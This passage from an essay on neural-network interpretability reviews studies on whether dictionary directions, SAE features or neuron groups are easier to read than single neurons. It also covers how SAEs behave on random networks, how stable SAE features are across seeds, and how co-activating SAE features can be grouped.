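The weak point is the step from 257 neurons to 23. Researchers who select the neurons with the clearest descriptions will get clusters that are easy to label, regardless of what the other 234 neurons do. Even among the 23, one of the two "Dallas" neurons has a description that is mainly about Houston. The clusters also come from reading descriptions rather than measuring co-activation. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily, and they call for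 principled ways to cluster them. Neuron groups could meet this need, and the researchers say their later automated system makes substantial progress towards this.

### What people can recognise

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026) tested directly whether people find dictionary directions easier to read than neurons. They recruited 481 people online and analysed the answers of 392 across three experiments.

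Each participant saw either neurons or dictionary directions from an image classifier, one at a time, for 40 trials. The right side of the screen showed nine images that activated the neuron or direction strongly, and the left side showed nine that activated it weakly. Two more images appeared in the middle, and the participant had to pick the one that belonged with those on the right. This is easy if the images on the right have something obvious in common.

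In the first experiment, a participant could choose correctly without noticing what the neuron responds to. For example, if the images on the right showed a tram and those on the left showed monkeys, the participant could rule out the monkey. In the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore took the images on the left from the same or related classes as those on the right.

| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary directions |
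|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original design | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, related classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, related classes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Because guessing would give 50%, the raw scores understate the differences. If people either saw the pattern or guessed, they saw it on about 52% of the trials with neurons in the second experiment and 70% of those with dictionary directions. The directions became easier to interpret in deeper layers, while neurons showed no reliable trend. By a gradient-based estimate, the directions affected ResNet50's output about as much as the neurons did, and VGG16's output slightly more, so the advantage did not come from choosing directions that had little effect on the output.

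ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 when the units were dictionary directions, but there was no significant difference when they were neurons. The directions in ResNet50 were spread over more neurons than those in VGG16, so Colin and colleagues suggest that examining neurons one at a time underestimates how interpretable ResNet50 is.

It is unclear how well this applies to SAEs, because the dictionary came from nonnegative matrix factorization, a different method. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activate it most, fitted ten directions to the layer's activations on them, and kept the one that was most often strongest. So they fitted each direction to a narrow set of images that already had something in common. They acknowledge that directions fitted to a whole layer still need testing, that they studied only two networks, and that their control for related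 classes was only partly successful.

The result may even support neuron groups. In this factorization, the weights are zero or positive, so each direction is a weighted list of neurons that are active together. Participants therefore, in effect, found combinations of neurons easier to read than single neurons. Showing them images chosen by the joint activity of an unweighted group would reveal whether the weights are necessary. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, uses two more demanding tests that would also suit groups. One is predicting where in a new image a feature will be active, and the other is describing accurately what the feature represents.

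Similar evidence comes from AlexNet, whose neurons Bau and colleagues had compared only with random directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that AlexNet's principal components are significantly easier to interpret than its neurons and also strongly affect what the network does. The paper recommends against using neurons as the basis for explaining networks like AlexNet.

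### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

A feature can be readable even if the model did not learn it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights.

Heap and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each sampled feature. To test the explanation, they gave the language model texts with certain tokens marked and asked it to judge, from the explanation, whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In many settings, explanations for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones, and several measures of how accurately the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also similar. As a control, they gave a trained model a new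 random vector each time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated. The explanations then scored close to chance.

An SAE can score well on a random network partly because the network still gives each word a consistent vector and most words are rare, which leaves sparse structure for the SAE to find. The resulting features mostly detect single tokens, so they are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly, but they object to treating a high score as evidence that the network learned something.

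Other measurements do distinguish trained networks from random ones. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues also cite two studies in which trained networks clearly did better: Bricken and colleagues' study of a one-layer model, and a study of models trained on chess. Among the Pythia models, the smallest showed a clearer gap than the largest.

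*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomizes part of the SAE instead of the model, comparing ordinary SAEs with versions in which the encoder W or the directions in D stay at random values. Classifiers that read the five most useful features did only 3–8% worse with the partly random SAEs. SAEs that could make only small adjustments to their random directions matched ordinary ReLU SAEs on some measures of reconstruction, and sometimes beat them. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that training found the right directions.

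Neuron groups need the same controls, but most of the studies described earlier did not try their grouping method on an untrained network.

### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE finds the features a model really uses, retraining it should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

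Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. A smaller pair on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Some of the features that were not shared were still meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation accurately predicted where it was active. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. Anyone who trained only the second SAE might have missed the legal feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the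 model uses.

Later work gives SAEs a partial defence. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a similar direction. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Many reappeared in almost every SAE, and a smaller set in almost none. (The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42%, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ.)

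Stable features, the ones that keep reappearing, also matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the unstable ones being less active. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of the explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, which more often concerned phrases, constructions and broader meanings.

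Even the unstable features follow a pattern. Individually they change from one SAE to the next, but together they cover much the same region of activation space. Suppose three features of one SAE lie along the axes of a three-dimensional space. A second SAE can cover exactly the same space with the directions

(2, 2, 1)/3, (−2, 1, 2)/3 and (1, −2, 2)/3,

which are also at right angles to one another. The highest similarity between a feature of the first SAE and one of the second is 2/3, so at a threshold of 0.7 none of them match, although both sets span the same space. This defends the SAE as a map of where a model's activity lies, but it concedes that some of the individual features are arbitrary.

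Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable dictionaries by pooling features from several SAEs, removing duplicates, and keeping those that reappear most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. This method requires training several SAEs instead of one. Other researchers have tried tying directions to real data points, or training on text generated by the model itself. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that SAEs can function well without having reproducible features, so good performance alone does not show that a dictionary is stable.

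Neurons don't have this stability problem, because neuron 460 is the same neuron every time someone studies the model. But the groups can change with the text and the grouping algorithm's starting point. Researchers have tested the stability of SAEs much more thoroughly than that of neuron groups, so the poor results for SAEs don't show that groups are more stable.

### Grouping the features of a dictionary

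SAE features, like neurons, can be grouped by co-activation. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025; appeared at ACL 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 16,384 features for each layer's residual stream.

They formed the groups from single prompts, such as one that gives the capitals of three countries and then asks for China's:

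1. For each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active on at least one token.
2. Link features in neighbouring layers if the Pearson correlation of their activations over the prompt's tokens is above 0.9.
3. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text, because these tend to be too general.
4. Treat each connected set of the remaining features as a group.

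Removing a few of these groups, by setting them to zero, changed the model's answer much more than removing the others. Deng and colleagues selected groups for concepts, such as China, and for relations, such as "capital city". They then tried to redirect the model's answers on differently worded prompts. For example, removing the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group should make the model answer "English" when asked about China's language.

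| Task and what they changed | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries, whole groups | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Facts about countries, one feature per group | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translating words, whole groups | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs, whole groups | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The groups worked well for countries and fairly well for translation, but often failed for verbs. Changing the relation to "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model handles such relations mainly in its attention heads, in which case these groups would largely miss them.

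Some groups were also more specific than others. Removing groups for countries left the model's accuracy on verbs at 100% and on translation at 93%. Removing groups for verbs reduced its accuracy on facts about countries to 73%, so the verb groups were partly useful for other tasks.

Labelling was still a problem with SAE features. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a feature whose automatic description mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. The researchers therefore chose groups partly by hand, looking at what changed when they removed each one, and used different rules for different tasks.

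The comparison with single features is the best evidence that grouping adds something to a dictionary, but it doesn't show that the features in a group work together. A prompt has only a few dozen tokens, so two features that are active only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1. The residual stream also carries information forward from layer to layer. A "China" group may therefore consist largely of one direction that a separate SAE has found again in each layer. Intervening in many layers would then work better than intervening in one simply because the model would be less likely to recover the original answer. Deng and colleagues could test this by amplifying the single best feature in every layer, or by comparing each group with random sets of equally active features from the same layers.
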